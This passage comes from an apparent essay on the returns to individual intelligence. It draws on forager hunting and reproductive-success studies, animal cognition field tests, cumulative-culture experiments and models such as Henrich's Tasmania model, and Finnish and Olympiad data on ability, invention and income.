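It is harder to say how much of this skill is intelligence. The part of the formula that builds up includes strength and stamina as well as knowledge and reasoning, and Koster and colleagues point out that strength and knowledge of the local environment both level off around the age when hunters peak. Lew-Levy, Reckin and colleagues (2017), in *How Do Hunter-Gatherer Children Learn Subsistence Skills?*, describe evidence for both learning and physical growth as sources of improvement. Aché men are strongest in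 their twenties but keep improving as hunters into their thirties, which suggests that they are still learning. Among the Meriam of Australia, however, children's choices of what to collect suit their size so well that growth alone might explain why older children bring back more.

### From skill to food

Extra skill is worth more in some tasks than in others. In *Foraging complexity and the evolution of childhood*, Pretelli, Ringen and Lew-Levy (2022) pooled published records on 714 children and adolescents from 28 societies. In their model, the harvest is proportional to *S*^η, where *S* is skill and the exponent η measures how strongly the harvest of a type of food depends on it. Each equal gain in skill adds more food than the last when η is above 1, and less when η is below 1. For example, a forager with half the skill of the best in camp would bring home 71% as much as the best when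 η is 0.5, but only 35% when η is 1.5.

Returns to skill diminished for fruit and accelerated for game and tubers. Pretelli and colleagues suggest that the weight of the load and the distance between patches keep even the best fruit collector from doing much better than average. A hunter has more room to improve. Yudkowsky's hunter, who gains nothing from outwitting deer by a wider margin, therefore fits these records poorly, at least for food. The comparison between foods is more reliable than any single value of η, because skill has no natural unit and the estimates for game vary widely between studies.

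Researchers have also measured knowledge separately from catches, with mixed results. Pretelli and colleagues cite work on the Tsimane of Bolivia, who hunt and farm, in which the knowledge needed to encounter animals had the largest effect on what a hunter brought home. But *Foraging and the importance of knowledge in Pemba, Tanzania* (2023) found that people who knew more about the local environment did not get better returns. One possible reason is that foragers can use what their companions know. If one person remembers where the shellfish are, everyone in the group collects more, and a comparison between them will show no benefit from remembering.

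Luck hides differences in skill too. Cognition and Culture's *Success or Prestige?* discusses a paper in which Kim Hill and Keith Kintigh used data from more than 14,000 days of hunting to ask whether anthropologists can tell good hunters from poor ones. In an invented example, suppose that one man makes a kill on 40% of his hunting days and another, who is 10% more successful, on 44%. An observer would need to follow each of them for about 2,400 days to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. Neighbours face much the same difficulty. They can pick out a man who is twice as good as the others, but a man who becomes slightly better may gain no extra reputation because nobody can see the improvement.

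### Who gains from a good hunter

The clever hunter in the earlier example kept 40% of his extra catch. Real hunters may keep much less. Hawkes, O'Connell and Blurton Jones (2001), in *Hunting and Nuclear Families*, analysed how the Hadza of Tanzania divide meat and found that little of the meat from large prey went to the hunter's own household. If the household in the example kept 10%, a hunter who caught 10% more would raise only a quarter of 1% more children:

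10% × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.25%

Yet the wives and children of better Hadza hunters were better nourished than those of other men. If these families did not get much extra meat from the hunters' kills, either hunting skill benefited them in some other way or their better nutrition had a different cause.

*Can Persistence Hunting Signal Male Quality?* (Longman, Wells and Stock, 2015) reviews the main explanations for why better hunters have more reproductive success. Even when meat is shared, a hunter's own family may benefit slightly more from his kills. The people he feeds may repay him later, though the anthropologist Eric Alden Smith doubted this because hunters seem to give meat away without requiring any in return. Neighbours may treat a good hunter's family well so that he stays in the camp. Hunting may also be a display, since a large kill advertises the hunter's fitness, intelligence or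 generosity to everyone who eats it, and this may win him allies and lovers. Finally, a trait such as good health could make a man both a better hunter and a more successful father, in which case the hunting itself contributes nothing.

These explanations imply different things about the value of intelligence. If a hunter's children benefit because they eat more, his fitness return depends on how much food he adds. If they benefit because he outperforms other men, his return is a relative payoff that depends on his rank.

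Uneven skill also affects whether sharing food is worthwhile. Anthropologists often explain sharing as insurance, since even a good hunter has bad weeks. But suppose one man averages 100 units of food, another averages 50, and they divide everything equally. Each gets 75 on average, so the better hunter gives up a quarter of his food for a steadier supply. Koster and colleagues argue that such unequal arrangements must have been common among foragers and that theorists of cooperation have given them too little attention.

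Generosity can make up for a lack of hunting skill. *Foraging Performance, Prosociality, and Kin Presence Do Not Predict Lifetime Reproductive Success* (Kraft, Venkataraman et al., 2018) describes earlier research on the Tsimane in which poor hunters known for sharing meat had about as much reproductive success as skilled hunters who were selfish.

### Status and surviving children

Good hunters usually have more children. In 2004, Smith reviewed studies of five foraging populations: the Aché, the Hadza, the !Kung of southern Africa, the Meriam, and the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. According to Kraft and colleagues' summary of the review, better hunters had greater reproductive success in all five.

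*Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies* (von Rueden and Jaeggi, 2016) gives the broadest estimate. It combines 288 associations, from 46 studies, between men's reproductive success and four kinds of status: physical size and strength, hunting ability, wealth, and political influence. The average association was 0.19 (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.31). For foragers alone it was 0.18 (0.05 to 0.32). These figures are Fisher's Z values, which are almost the same as ordinary correlations at this size. A correlation of 0.18 means that differences in status account statistically for about 3% of the differences in reproductive success.

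Among other primates, the association between a male's rank and his mating success was 0.80 on the same scale, or an ordinary correlation of about 0.66. Rank accounts for about 44% of the variation in mating success. Status seems to increase men's reproductive success much less than that of male monkeys and apes, though the comparison is rough because the human studies also counted births and surviving children. Von Rueden and Jaeggi mention several possible reasons, including people's dependence on one another for food, women's choice of partners, and the ability of ordinary men to band together against a bully.

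The association between men's status and reproductive success was no weaker among foragers than among farmers, even though many foragers try to stop anyone from becoming too important. It also did not depend on the kind of status. Hunting ability helped a man about as much as wealth or a powerful body, so it is difficult to attribute the benefit to intelligence in particular.

Men's status was also much more closely associated with how many children they fathered than with how many of those children survived. In societies that allow men several wives, the estimated association was 0.25 for births but only 0.08 for child survival. Much of the payoff therefore seems to come from competing with other men for wives and lovers, so it depends on relative status. In societies without polygyny, the association between status and the number of surviving children was about a third smaller.

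Marriage customs limit how much a talented hunter can gain reproductively. *Reproductive inequality in humans and other mammals* (2023) lists 25 foraging populations. Only two treated polygyny as normal, and another 13 tolerated it but rarely practised it. Across 90 populations of all kinds, the study found that inequality in the number of children people have hardly depends on how they get their food.

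Intelligence probably contributes to some kinds of status more than to others. Tsimane men gain prestige through leadership, public speaking and hunting, and through newer skills such as dealing with markets and towns, according to *The Tsimane Health and Life History Project*. Men with more prestige had more children within marriage, and fewer of those children died. The main reason appeared to be that these men married women who began having children earlier. Dealing with markets and towns may well take intelligence, but public speaking also takes confidence, and a leader needs people's trust.

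The Batek of Malaysia are an exception to the general pattern. Kirk and Karen Endicott lived with a group of them in the rainforest in 1975 and 1976 and recorded the food people collected and shared on 93 days. Researchers continued to visit until 2016, by which time even the youngest people in the original sample were about 55. Kraft and colleagues could therefore count the lifetime number of children of 25 men and 19 women. Men and women who brought in more food did not have more children, and neither did people who shared more widely or lived among more relatives. Kraft and colleagues suggest that equality and very low child mortality left good foragers with little to gain.

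With so few people, however, the study could easily have missed an effect of ordinary size. If the true correlation among Batek men were 0.18, a sample of 25 would produce a statistically significant result only about one time in seven, compared with nearly three times in four for a correlation of 0.5. The result is good evidence that foraging skill did not have a very large effect on Batek family size, but weak evidence that it had none.

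### Direct tests on animals

The most direct way to measure a fitness return is to test how well individuals solve problems and then follow them through life. *Cognitive performance is linked to fitness in a wild primate* (Fichtel, Henke-von der Malsburg and Kappeler, 2023) reports a study of this kind on gray mouse lemurs, small nocturnal primates from Madagascar that typically live for about three years. The researchers caught 198 lemurs, tested their problem-solving, spatial memory, self-restraint and understanding of cause and effect, and released them after no more than three nights at a time. They estimated how long each animal survived by recapturing the lemurs later.

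The analysis covered 147 lemurs that had completed at least three of the tests. A lemur whose average score was one standard deviation worse than another's, a typical difference between individuals, had about a 36% higher risk of dying at any given time. The estimate is imprecise, and the increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 76%. Body weight mattered about as much. Cleverer lemurs were no heavier, so if their abilities did help them survive, it was probably not by making them fatter.

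Lemurs that did well on one test did not tend to do well on the others, so the average score may not measure anything like general intelligence. None of the four tests clearly predicted survival on its own. The most adventurous lemurs scored worse but lived longer, other things being equal. Fichtel and colleagues suggest that some animals do well by exploring quickly and others by gathering accurate information, and that the two approaches may work about equally well.

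Survival is also only part of fitness, because a long-lived animal could still have few offspring. The results for reproduction are mixed. Fichtel and colleagues cite one study in which female Western Australian magpies with higher general ability reproduced more successfully, and another in which male spotted bowerbirds with higher ability did not. Among Arabian babblers, older females did worse on the tests but raised more young, which may mean that they give up some mental performance to breed.

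*Demonstrating the reproductive consequences of cognition* (Healy, 2025) concludes that researchers still lack "clear and compelling data" that better thinking leads to more offspring. Healy, one of the two critics of the guppy experiments, raises similar objections to the field studies. Body size and condition have the largest effects on reproduction, so any effect of intelligence is hard to detect. Many studies also use standard puzzles from laboratory psychology, such as opening a box of food, which an animal may solve through persistence or luck. Pheasants that did worse on such tasks even survived better.

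She recommends studying the things animals learn from experience that affect their breeding. In one experiment, researchers made zebra finches build nests from material of a colour they disliked. Birds that raised young in those nests preferred that colour the next time. The birds clearly learned something that matters for reproduction, but the experiment does not show that faster learners raise more chicks.

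We cannot use animal studies to estimate the reproductive payoff of intelligence in humans. A mouse lemur does not have to share its food with a camp, so it keeps more of the benefit of a good idea than a Hadza hunter does. But it also cannot learn from knowledge accumulated over several generations, as the hunter can.

### Living foragers and ancestral ones

Lew-Levy and colleagues warn that modern foragers "are not direct analogues to the past". All of them now get some food from domesticated plants or animals. In the 1970s, the Batek got about 40% of their calories from farm products, mostly rice, which they got by collecting and trading rattan, a climbing palm used for furniture. A poor hunter who could trade for rice was less likely to go hungry than an ancestor who couldn't. Marriage has changed too. Von Rueden and Jaeggi attribute some of the monogamy in their sample to contact with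 Christianity, and note that status might have brought ancestral men more children than it brings foragers today.

*Menopause Averted a Midlife Energetic Crisis With Help From Older Dependent Children* (Hagen, 2026) reports that the Hadza population has been growing by 1.38% a year, and that most other foraging populations studied recently have also grown quickly. At that rate, a population would multiply about 900,000 times in a thousand years. Ancestral populations could not have sustained this growth, and one proposal is that they grew for a while and then crashed. If most of the selection for skill took place during the crashes, when only the best-fed families survived, anthropologists who visit while a population is growing will observe very little of it.

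### Whether the fitness return is modest

Von Rueden and Jaeggi found a modest correlation, about 0.18, between men's status and reproductive success among foragers. Their four kinds of status do not include a test of reasoning or memory. Koster and colleagues measured catches, and Kraft and colleagues measured foraging and sharing, so it is an assumption that the return to intelligence is also modest. Using the 0.18 figure to estimate that return requires guessing how closely intelligence is related to status.

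Suppose that intelligence and status have a correlation of 0.3 and that intelligence affects family size only through status. The correlation between intelligence and family size would be 0.3 × 0.18, or 0.054. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, researchers would need complete family histories and test scores for about 2,700 men, many more than all the hunters in Koster's database. Smaller effects require even larger samples, such as the 1% more children that the clever hunter in the earlier example had than his neighbours. If families average three surviving children with a standard deviation of two, a study would need about 70,000 men like him and 70,000 ordinary hunters to detect that difference reliably.

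Such effects are small for a statistician but large for natural selection. With the same family sizes, a correlation of 0.054 means that a man one standard deviation above average in intelligence has about 0.11 more surviving children, an advantage of 3.6%. If women gain nothing, the average advantage across both sexes is 1.8%. If half of the variation in intelligence is genetic in a way that parents pass on to children, the population's average would rise by 0.9% of a standard deviation each generation:

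1.8% × 0.5 = 0.9%

That would add up to one standard deviation in about 2,800 years and more than a hundred over 300,000 years. The second figure is absurd, so at least one of the assumptions cannot have held for long.

Several explanations are possible. The calculation includes the reproductive benefit of intelligence through status but omits the disadvantages of a larger brain, which may have cancelled that benefit. Good health and nutrition in boyhood may raise both intelligence and reproductive success, which would produce a real correlation without the next generation inheriting any extra intelligence. Von Rueden and Jaeggi add that a high-status man may owe his success to a combination of genes that his children do not inherit intact. Intelligence may also be less strongly related to a forager's status than the assumed 0.3.

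## Experiments and archaeological evidence on accumulated knowledge

Foragers in the same camp have learned much the same things. Even the least able Hadza hunter has a bow, poisoned arrows and a detailed knowledge of animals, and he owes most of this to other people. Comparing hunters within a camp therefore shows little about how much of their success comes from individual intelligence and how much from knowledge that earlier generations accumulated. To separate the two, we would need to see how well capable people manage without that knowledge.

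Something similar happened in Australia in 1861. The year before, Robert O'Hara Burke, a police officer, and William John Wills, a surveyor who had worked at a scientific observatory, had left Melbourne to cross the continent. They turned back near the north coast and reached their depot at Cooper Creek a few hours after the men waiting there had left. The Yandruwandha, who lived along the creek, gave them fish and cakes made from nardoo, a fern with hard spore cases that people grind into flour. Burke and Wills began gathering and grinding nardoo themselves. Wills wrote in his journal that he liked it but it did not seem to nourish them. Both men died around the end of June. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha fed him until a search party arrived in September.

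Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. The Yandruwandha's way of preparing nardoo may have removed much of the danger, and one explanation of the deaths is that the explorers left out steps because they didn't know their purpose. Even an excellent chemist could not have explained those steps, because nobody had yet discovered vitamins.

The story shows that able people can starve where others live well, but not how much intelligence matters compared with knowledge. The explorers were exhausted and underfed before they ate any nardoo, Burke had driven away some of the people who were helping them, and we cannot know how a cleverer pair would have done. King survived because of the Yandruwandha's generosity, without having to master their techniques. Developing the safe method may itself have taken great intelligence, or only many generations of small changes.

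### How long a technique survives

A method like this lasts only if each generation learns it from the one before. Let *p* be the chance that a learner copies it correctly and then passes it on to one other person. The expected number of people in the chain is

1 + *p* + *p*² + *p*³ + … = 1/(1 − *p*)

This formula gives the earlier figures of ten people at 90% accuracy and twenty at 95%. Halving the error rate doubles how long the technique lasts, so an improvement from 98% to 99%, which a teacher would hardly notice, lengthens the chain from 50 people to 100.

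Additional learners help even more. Suppose two people in each generation independently try to learn the technique, and one success is enough to preserve it. At 90% accuracy, both fail once in 100 generations, so the technique lasts 100 generations on average. With three learners, it lasts 1,000.

Lewis and Laland (2012), in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, used a computer simulation to study what happens when techniques last long enough for people to build on them. A simulated society starts with two simple techniques and can invent eight more from scratch. At each of 5,000 steps, it invents one of these eight, combines two techniques it already has, modifies one, or loses one. A lower rate of loss represents more accurate copying, since techniques that people copy badly disappear sooner.

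The rate of loss explained 75% of the variation in how rich and complex the societies' techniques became. The rate of combination explained 30% and the rate of modification 10%, while the rate of new invention made no significant difference. These figures come from separate analyses, so they add up to more than 100%. Techniques accumulated only when losses made up at most half of all steps, and accumulation increased sharply when that share fell from 50% to 40%.

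Part of this follows from how the simulation works. Nearly every step adds one technique or removes one, so if *r* is the rate of loss, the expected change per step is about (1 − *r*) − *r*, or 1 − 2*r*. At *r* = 0.4 a society gains about 200 techniques in every 1,000 steps, and at *r* = 0.6 it soon has none left. The threshold of 0.5 is where gains and losses balance, and does not mean that people need to copy correctly half the time. But loss remained the most important factor when Lewis and Laland let all four rates vary independently.

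The simulation is a poor test of whether intelligence matters. Nobody in it can invent a complex technique from scratch, as Lewis and Laland acknowledge, and a modification is as likely to make a technique worse as better. Cleverer people in real societies might improve a technique more often than they make it worse. Lewis and Laland also note that nobody had measured how accurately different species copy, so we do not know where real societies fall on the simulation's scale of copying accuracy.

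### Group size in the laboratory

Experiments on people can show whether larger groups really do retain difficult techniques. In 2013 the biologist Maxime Derex and his colleagues recruited 366 male students, as Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools* describes, and put them in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 to play a computer game. After watching demonstrations, each player could make arrowheads, which were simple but brought in little, or a fishing net, which was harder to make and more rewarding. Players could see how successful the others in their group were and choose whom to copy. After 15 rounds, some groups no longer made nets at all:

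| Players in group | Number of groups | Groups making only arrowheads | Number expected from independent players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 8 | 9.6 |
| 4 | 12 | 5 | 4.9 |
| 8 | 12 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 16 | 12 | 1 | 0.3 |

The last column uses an estimate from Derex (2014), in *Derex et al. reply*, that a person playing alone would have had an 80% chance of making only arrowheads by the end. If players do not affect one another, the chance that nobody in a group of *n* still makes nets is 0.8^*n*, which is 64% for a pair and less than 3% for a group of 16.

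Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, concluded from the same data that larger groups had performed worse. They argued that if each person in the large groups had done as well as each person in the small ones, even fewer large groups would have lost the net. Derex replied that the results are close to what independent players would produce. Individuals in larger groups were somewhat more likely to make nets, but the difference could easily have been chance (*p* = 0.11).

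Both sides can accept that larger groups lost the net less often. The table suggests this is because somebody is more likely to manage the difficult task in a group of 16 than in a smaller group. Group size can therefore preserve a technique without making anyone better at it.

Other experiments have given conflicting results. In one, described in *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture*, people learned complex knots, and skills accumulated much more successfully when each newcomer could watch five people than when each could watch only one. In another, people made paper planes, which flew further over successive generations when each person had one predecessor to learn from, but did not improve with two or four. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, which reports this experiment, suggests that the additional planes overwhelmed people's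 working memory. With one predecessor, the planes improved about as much as they did when people practised alone.

A group's structure may matter as well as its size. Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, had people and computer-controlled players make virtual objects. Large populations whose members were only partially connected made the most complex ones, plausibly because separate subgroups try different approaches and can later combine them, while a fully connected group may settle on one approach too soon.

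### A wheel that improved without better understanding

Derex and the anthropologist Robert Boyd later worked on an experiment testing whether people need to understand a technology to improve it. French university students tried to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible by moving a weight along each of its four spokes. Each student had five attempts, then passed the last two arrangements and their speeds to the next student in a chain of five. Afterwards the students took a ten-question test on which of two wheels would be faster.

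In the 14 chains that passed on only this information, the average speed on the final attempt rose from 123.6 metres per hour for the first student to 145.7 for the fifth. This cut the time to roll down the track from about 29 seconds to 25, and the fastest possible wheel would have taken a little over 23. Scores on the test did not rise, averaging 4.6 out of ten at the start of the chains and 4.5 at the end.

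In another 14 chains, students could also write down a theory for their successor, but the wheels improved at about the same rate. A wheel's speed depends on how close the weights are to the axle and where the wheel's centre of mass starts, but only 6 of the 56 students who inherited a theory received one that covered both factors. Those who inherited a theory about one factor learned more about that factor and less about the other, apparently because they tried a narrower range of wheels.

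The experiment is strong evidence that people can improve a device by keeping what works, even when they cannot explain why it works, but it is weaker evidence that intelligence contributes little. The students tended to try arrangements that gave the wheel a good start rather than placing the weights at random, and these intuitions sped up the search even though they earned few points on the test. Also, no one in the experiment made 25 attempts alone, so some of the improvement may have come from extra attempts rather than from passing results between people.

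Researchers still disagree about how important understanding is. *Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution* mentions a second experiment with the same framework, in which understanding did speed up improvement. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that understanding becomes necessary when circumstances change, for example when the original materials run out. Having students redesign the wheel for a steeper track or heavier weights might have tested this.

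History differs from all these experiments in ways that could change the result. The researchers choose a task that has a good solution and show people accurate scores straight away. Foragers rarely get such clear information. For example, luck hides small differences in hunting skill, so people may often copy the wrong person. But an apprentice can ask questions and has years to learn a skill, while a student in an experiment has minutes. Knowledge also doesn't always improve as people pass it on. In *When the City Speaks*, people adopted one another's ways of describing routes, but the descriptions did not become steadily better suited to each city's layout.

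### The dispute over Tasmania

The best-known historical case is Tasmania, which rising seas separated from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. Henrich (2004) argued in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* that over the next 8,000 years or so Tasmanians lost valuable technologies, probably including bone tools, cold-weather clothing, fishing spears and boomerangs. He attributed the losses to a drop in the number of people who could learn from one another, and did not assume that their intelligence had changed.

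In his model, young people try to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. Most of them fall short, but a few do better by luck or talent, and the next generation copies the best of these. A large population is more likely to include someone exceptional. Let *M* be the number of people who learn from one another, α the average loss of skill in copying, and β a measure of how much learners differ. Some learners copy only their parents, so let *q* be the share who copy the most skilled person. The average skill then changes in each generation by

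*q* × [−α + β × (ln *M* + 0.577)]

Skill declines when the part in square brackets is negative, which happens when *M* is smaller than *e*^(α/β − 0.577). The critical population is about 1,700 for a technique with α/β = 8 and about 4,600 for a harder one with α/β = 9. A population of 4,000, roughly the size that researchers often give for Tasmania before European settlement, would maintain the first technique and gradually lose the second. These ratios are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for any Tasmanian tool.

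Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, objected that foragers learn mainly from their parents. In simulations where people copied only a parent or followed the majority, population size had no effect on skill. They also questioned whether a drop in skill leads people to lose a technology. People whose daily catch with nets falls from 100 fish to 90 may keep using nets, practise more, or trade for other food.

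Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, replied that copying from parents is usually only a first stage. Aka foragers in Central Africa, for example, say that they learned most skills from a parent, but boys and young men also learn hunting from great elephant hunters. In the equation, if only one learner in ten copies the best person, *q* is 0.1 and skill changes a tenth as fast, but the critical population stays the same. The effect of population disappears only if *q* is exactly zero. Henrich and colleagues also pointed out that a small loss of knowledge can make a whole technology useless, since people who forget how to make bowstrings can no longer use their bows.

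This reply largely answers the objection to the model, but not the doubts about Tasmania, which Henrich and colleagues left for a separate paper. Leiden University's *Population size fails to explain the evolution of complex culture* (2016) reports that the Tasmanian evidence conflicts with the models' predictions. According to an archaeological review cited in the paper on paper planes, after Tasmanians became isolated they lost simple bone tools but were making more complex things, including clothes and canoes. People may stop making a tool because they have forgotten how or because they no longer need it, and the archaeological remains could look the same in both cases. The climate was changing during this period, so needs probably changed too.

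A clearer example is the loss of a Tongan weaving technique, though this followed European contact rather than isolation. The technique had impressed Captain Cook's expedition in the eighteenth century, but modern weavers had to begin reconstructing it from a tattered museum specimen. Henrich and colleagues cite a study that estimated α and β from the work of Tongan women learning a new weaving technique. It found that skills could plausibly decline if the teachers were not good enough.

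### Population and toolkits

If population size has a general effect, it should appear in comparisons of many societies. In 2010 Michelle Kline and Boyd counted the kinds of fishing and shellfish-gathering tools in ten Oceanic island societies. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds, while Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. Hawaii had 250 times as many people and about 5.5 times as many kinds of tools, or roughly 24% more kinds for each doubling of the population.

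Contact with other islands may explain some of the exceptions. Yap, which had frequent contact with its neighbours, had 43 kinds of tools for about 4,800 people, while more isolated Manus had only 28 for 13,000. But the Trobriand Islands were also well connected and had only 19. Ten societies are too few to establish how much contact matters.

*Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found a similar pattern among 40 groups of farmers and herders, with larger populations having more tools and more complex ones. Studies of hunter-gatherers, however, have generally found no such relationship, according to the summary of field evidence in *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation* (Kempe and Mesoudi, 2014).

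Henrich and colleagues argue that these studies counted the wrong population. The theory concerns the number of people who learn from one another, which may be far larger than the census count of one group. Migliano and Vinicius (2022), in *The origins of human cumulative culture*, report that forager families move camp every 16 days on average. A male chimpanzee may see about 20 adult males use tools in his lifetime, while a forager may see more than 300. This is a reasonable explanation of why the studies found no relationship, but it makes the theory harder to refute unless researchers measure contact independently.

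Causation may also run the other way. Better nets and canoes let an island feed more people, so technology could increase population even if population had no effect on technology. The experiments avoid this problem because researchers assign people to groups. They are therefore better evidence that group size has an effect, though they cannot measure how large the effect was in prehistory.

### Why the same mind becomes more valuable

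If individual intelligence and accumulated knowledge multiply each other in producing human technology, we cannot divide that technology into a percentage from each, just as we cannot divide a rectangle's area into a part from its width and a part from its height. We can still ask how a change in one affects the value of the other.

Suppose a forager thinks of a way to save an hour's work a day. If only her camp of 25 uses it, and the camp has a 90% chance of passing it on to each new generation, the idea lasts ten generations on average and helps about 250 people. If more people learn it and the chance rises to 99%, it helps 2,500. If her camp also belongs to a network of 500 people who all adopt it, it helps 50,000. Her intelligence and the time her own household saves during her lifetime are the same in all three cases.

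A larger stock of knowledge also gives an inventor more techniques to combine. Ten techniques can form 45 pairs, while 100 can form 4,950. Most pairs are useless, and a larger stock takes longer to learn, but someone who is good at spotting useful combinations has many more to find. In the notation used earlier, an increase in *K* or *N* can raise the technological return ∂*V*/∂*c* without changing the fitness return *F*′(*c*).

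Copying can even make the fitness return to invention negative. Imagine that a new trap brings 10 units of food to anyone who uses it. The inventor gives up 6 units' worth of hunting to develop it, while each neighbour gives up only 1 to copy it. The inventor gains 4 units and each of the 24 neighbours gains 9, so the camp gains 220 units in total:

4 + 24 × 9 = 220

The inventor is better off than before but has fallen behind everyone else in the camp. Because fitness is relative, selection within the camp would favour people who wait for others to invent things, though if everybody waits, nobody gets a trap. Invention can persist if inventors benefit for a while before others copy them, or if neighbours repay them. Strong selection for intelligence in a species with culture may therefore favour good learners more than good inventors.

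Accurate copying does not evolve easily either. *The evolution of high-fidelity social learning* (2020) found, using a model, that it evolves when learning alone is frequent and reduces fitness only slightly, techniques are complex, and problems are difficult. Less accurate copying evolves when learning alone is infrequent and reduces fitness more, and it is more robust when techniques are simple and problems are easy. If accurate copying requires stricter conditions, that may help explain why many animals learn from one another but few, if any, accumulate technology as people do.

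### Whether accumulation itself needs high intelligence

Many researchers who emphasise culture still consider individual ability essential. Pinker treats reasoning and shared knowledge as complementary in his account of the cognitive niche, and in Derex and Boyd's experiment participants' reasoning was important for producing innovations. *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, which describes a basket-making experiment, suggests that the ability to predict an action's effects allowed beginners to design baskets for the first time, and may allow someone who finds a discarded tool to work out how its maker built it.

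Henrich and Tennie's *Cultural Evolution in Chimpanzees and Humans* discusses a study in which researchers showed two-year-old children, chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans how to solve eight tasks, each with two possible solutions. Only the children showed any sign of copying on their first attempt. They could also learn from failed demonstrations or from seeing only the finished result, while the other apes showed no evidence of doing either.

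Migliano and Vinicius attribute the apes' inaccurate copying mainly to social life. Chimpanzee dominance hierarchies make it hard to watch a skilled individual closely for long. This may explain much of the inaccurate copying in the wild, but it explains the experiment less convincingly, because the apes there received demonstrations and still copied poorly. Differences in upbringing could also have contributed, since human toddlers grow up among people who constantly encourage them to imitate.

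Large brains may have evolved partly because they made people better at learning from others. In the simulations of *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (2018), if social learning was already widespread, large brains and reliance on other people's knowledge evolved under a wide range of conditions once copying was more than about 85% accurate. When most individuals began by learning alone, copying had to be nearly 100% accurate, although the researchers had deliberately made conditions unfavourable to social learning.

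Experiments on students cannot show how much intelligence the accumulation of knowledge requires, because they vary group size or the information people receive while ability stays within the normal human range. Henrich's model gives some idea of what a change in ability might do. If better learners reduced the average loss in copying, α, by 10%, with everything else unchanged, α/β for the harder technique would fall from 9 to 8.1, and the critical population would fall from about 4,600 people to 1,850. This small improvement in learning would help preserve the technique as much as a population two and a half times as large, even if none of the learners ever invented anything.

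## Population records of ability, invention, income and family size

In Henrich's model, better learners help a population keep its knowledge. Schools, books and firms preserve most knowledge in an industrial society, so the main question is what a more able person adds to the huge stock that already exists. Finland, Norway and Sweden have unusually good records for answering it, because for decades their armies gave most young men a reasoning test. Researchers can link the scores to later patents, income and number of children. The field studies of foragers had no such scores.

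### Test scores and patents

Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues (2023), in *Parental Education and Invention*, linked European patents to 1.45 million people in Finland born between 1953 and 1981. They defined inventors as people with at least one patent, who made up 1.2% of the men and 0.15% of the women. For men who had done military service since 1982, they also had scores on a visuospatial test, in which people choose the piece that completes a pattern. Schooling probably affects scores on this test less than scores on vocabulary or arithmetic tests.

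*On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023) reports that about 7% of the men with the highest visuospatial score held a patent, compared with less than 1% of those below the median. The share rises all the way up the scale. Patents are a rough measure of invention, since a trivial one counts as much as a valuable one and people leave many useful ideas unpatented.

Some of the sevenfold difference may come from family background. Children of the highest-income parents were about ten times as likely to become inventors as children of the poorest. Much of this gap disappeared when Aghion and colleagues took the parents' education into account. But educated parents might also pass on talent, so the researchers needed a source of differences in education that had little to do with talent. They used the distance from each parent's birthplace to the nearest university when the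 parent was 19, because people who live near a university are more likely to get a degree.

By this method, having a parent with a master's degree greatly increased a child's chance of becoming an inventor. The results were similar among the men with test scores. The effect became much weaker after Finland introduced comprehensive schools in the early 1970s, replacing a system that sorted children into different kinds of school. Under the old system, some able children had evidently missed the chance to become inventors.

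### Differences within the top 1%

A test for conscripts cannot distinguish well between people who get almost everything right. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which began in the United States in 1971, avoided this problem by giving a university entrance test to children of about 12 or 13. It then followed the highest scorers for decades. Even among children in the top 1% for their age, the top quarter of that group later obtained more patents and published more scientific research than the bottom quarter.

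Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, studied a still more select group, teenagers who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad. The contest has six difficult problems worth 42 points in total. The contestants took part between 1981 and 2000, and about 48% of them won a medal, 8% of them gold, as Mother Jones' *Too Much of the World’s Math Talent Is Going to Waste* reports. In a summary for the University of Bath, Agarwal and Gaule write that each additional point went with 2.6% more mathematics publications and 4.5% more citations over a lifetime. If these percentages compound, a contestant with ten more points than a teammate would publish about 29% more and receive about 55% more citations:

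1.026¹⁰ ≈ 1.29

1.045¹⁰ ≈ 1.55

Other mathematicians would therefore cite each of the stronger contestant's papers about 20% more often, which suggests that the stronger contestant does not produce more papers by lowering their quality.

Two days of problems give a noisy measure of talent, which makes the relation between talent and later publications look weaker than it is. Selection can also weaken it, because teams choose people who are talented, well trained or both, so a contestant with slightly less talent has often made up for it with practice. Other factors may make the relation look stronger than it is. A medal may help someone get into a good university, and a teenager who loves mathematics is more likely both to train for the contest and to become a mathematician. Counts of mathematics papers also miss other valuable work, such as the programming language Python, created by the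 bronze medalist Guido van Rossum.

Many of the most celebrated mathematicians succeeded at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but not all. Two of the four winners of the 2026 Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, had won gold there, according to the Olympiad's *Former IMO Contestants Among the 2026 Fields Medalists* (2026). The other two had never competed. Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang conclude in *Finding Young Einsteins* that success in teenage science competitions, which produce about 1,000 medallists a year, is also a strong signal of talent.

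These studies are evidence that ability continues to matter for research above a moderately high level. They don't show how much of the difference between contestants comes from ability alone.

### What inventors keep

Income is a less direct measure of research than papers and patents, because inventors receive only part of what their inventions are worth. In *On the Returns to Invention within Firms*, Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues (2018) linked Finnish patents to the incomes of inventors and of other people in the same firms. Inventors received 8% of the total private return (the extra income that went to people connected with the firm), according to Marginal Revolution's *Who gets the gains from innovation?* (2018). Entrepreneurs received over 44%, blue-collar workers about 26%, and white-collar workers the rest.

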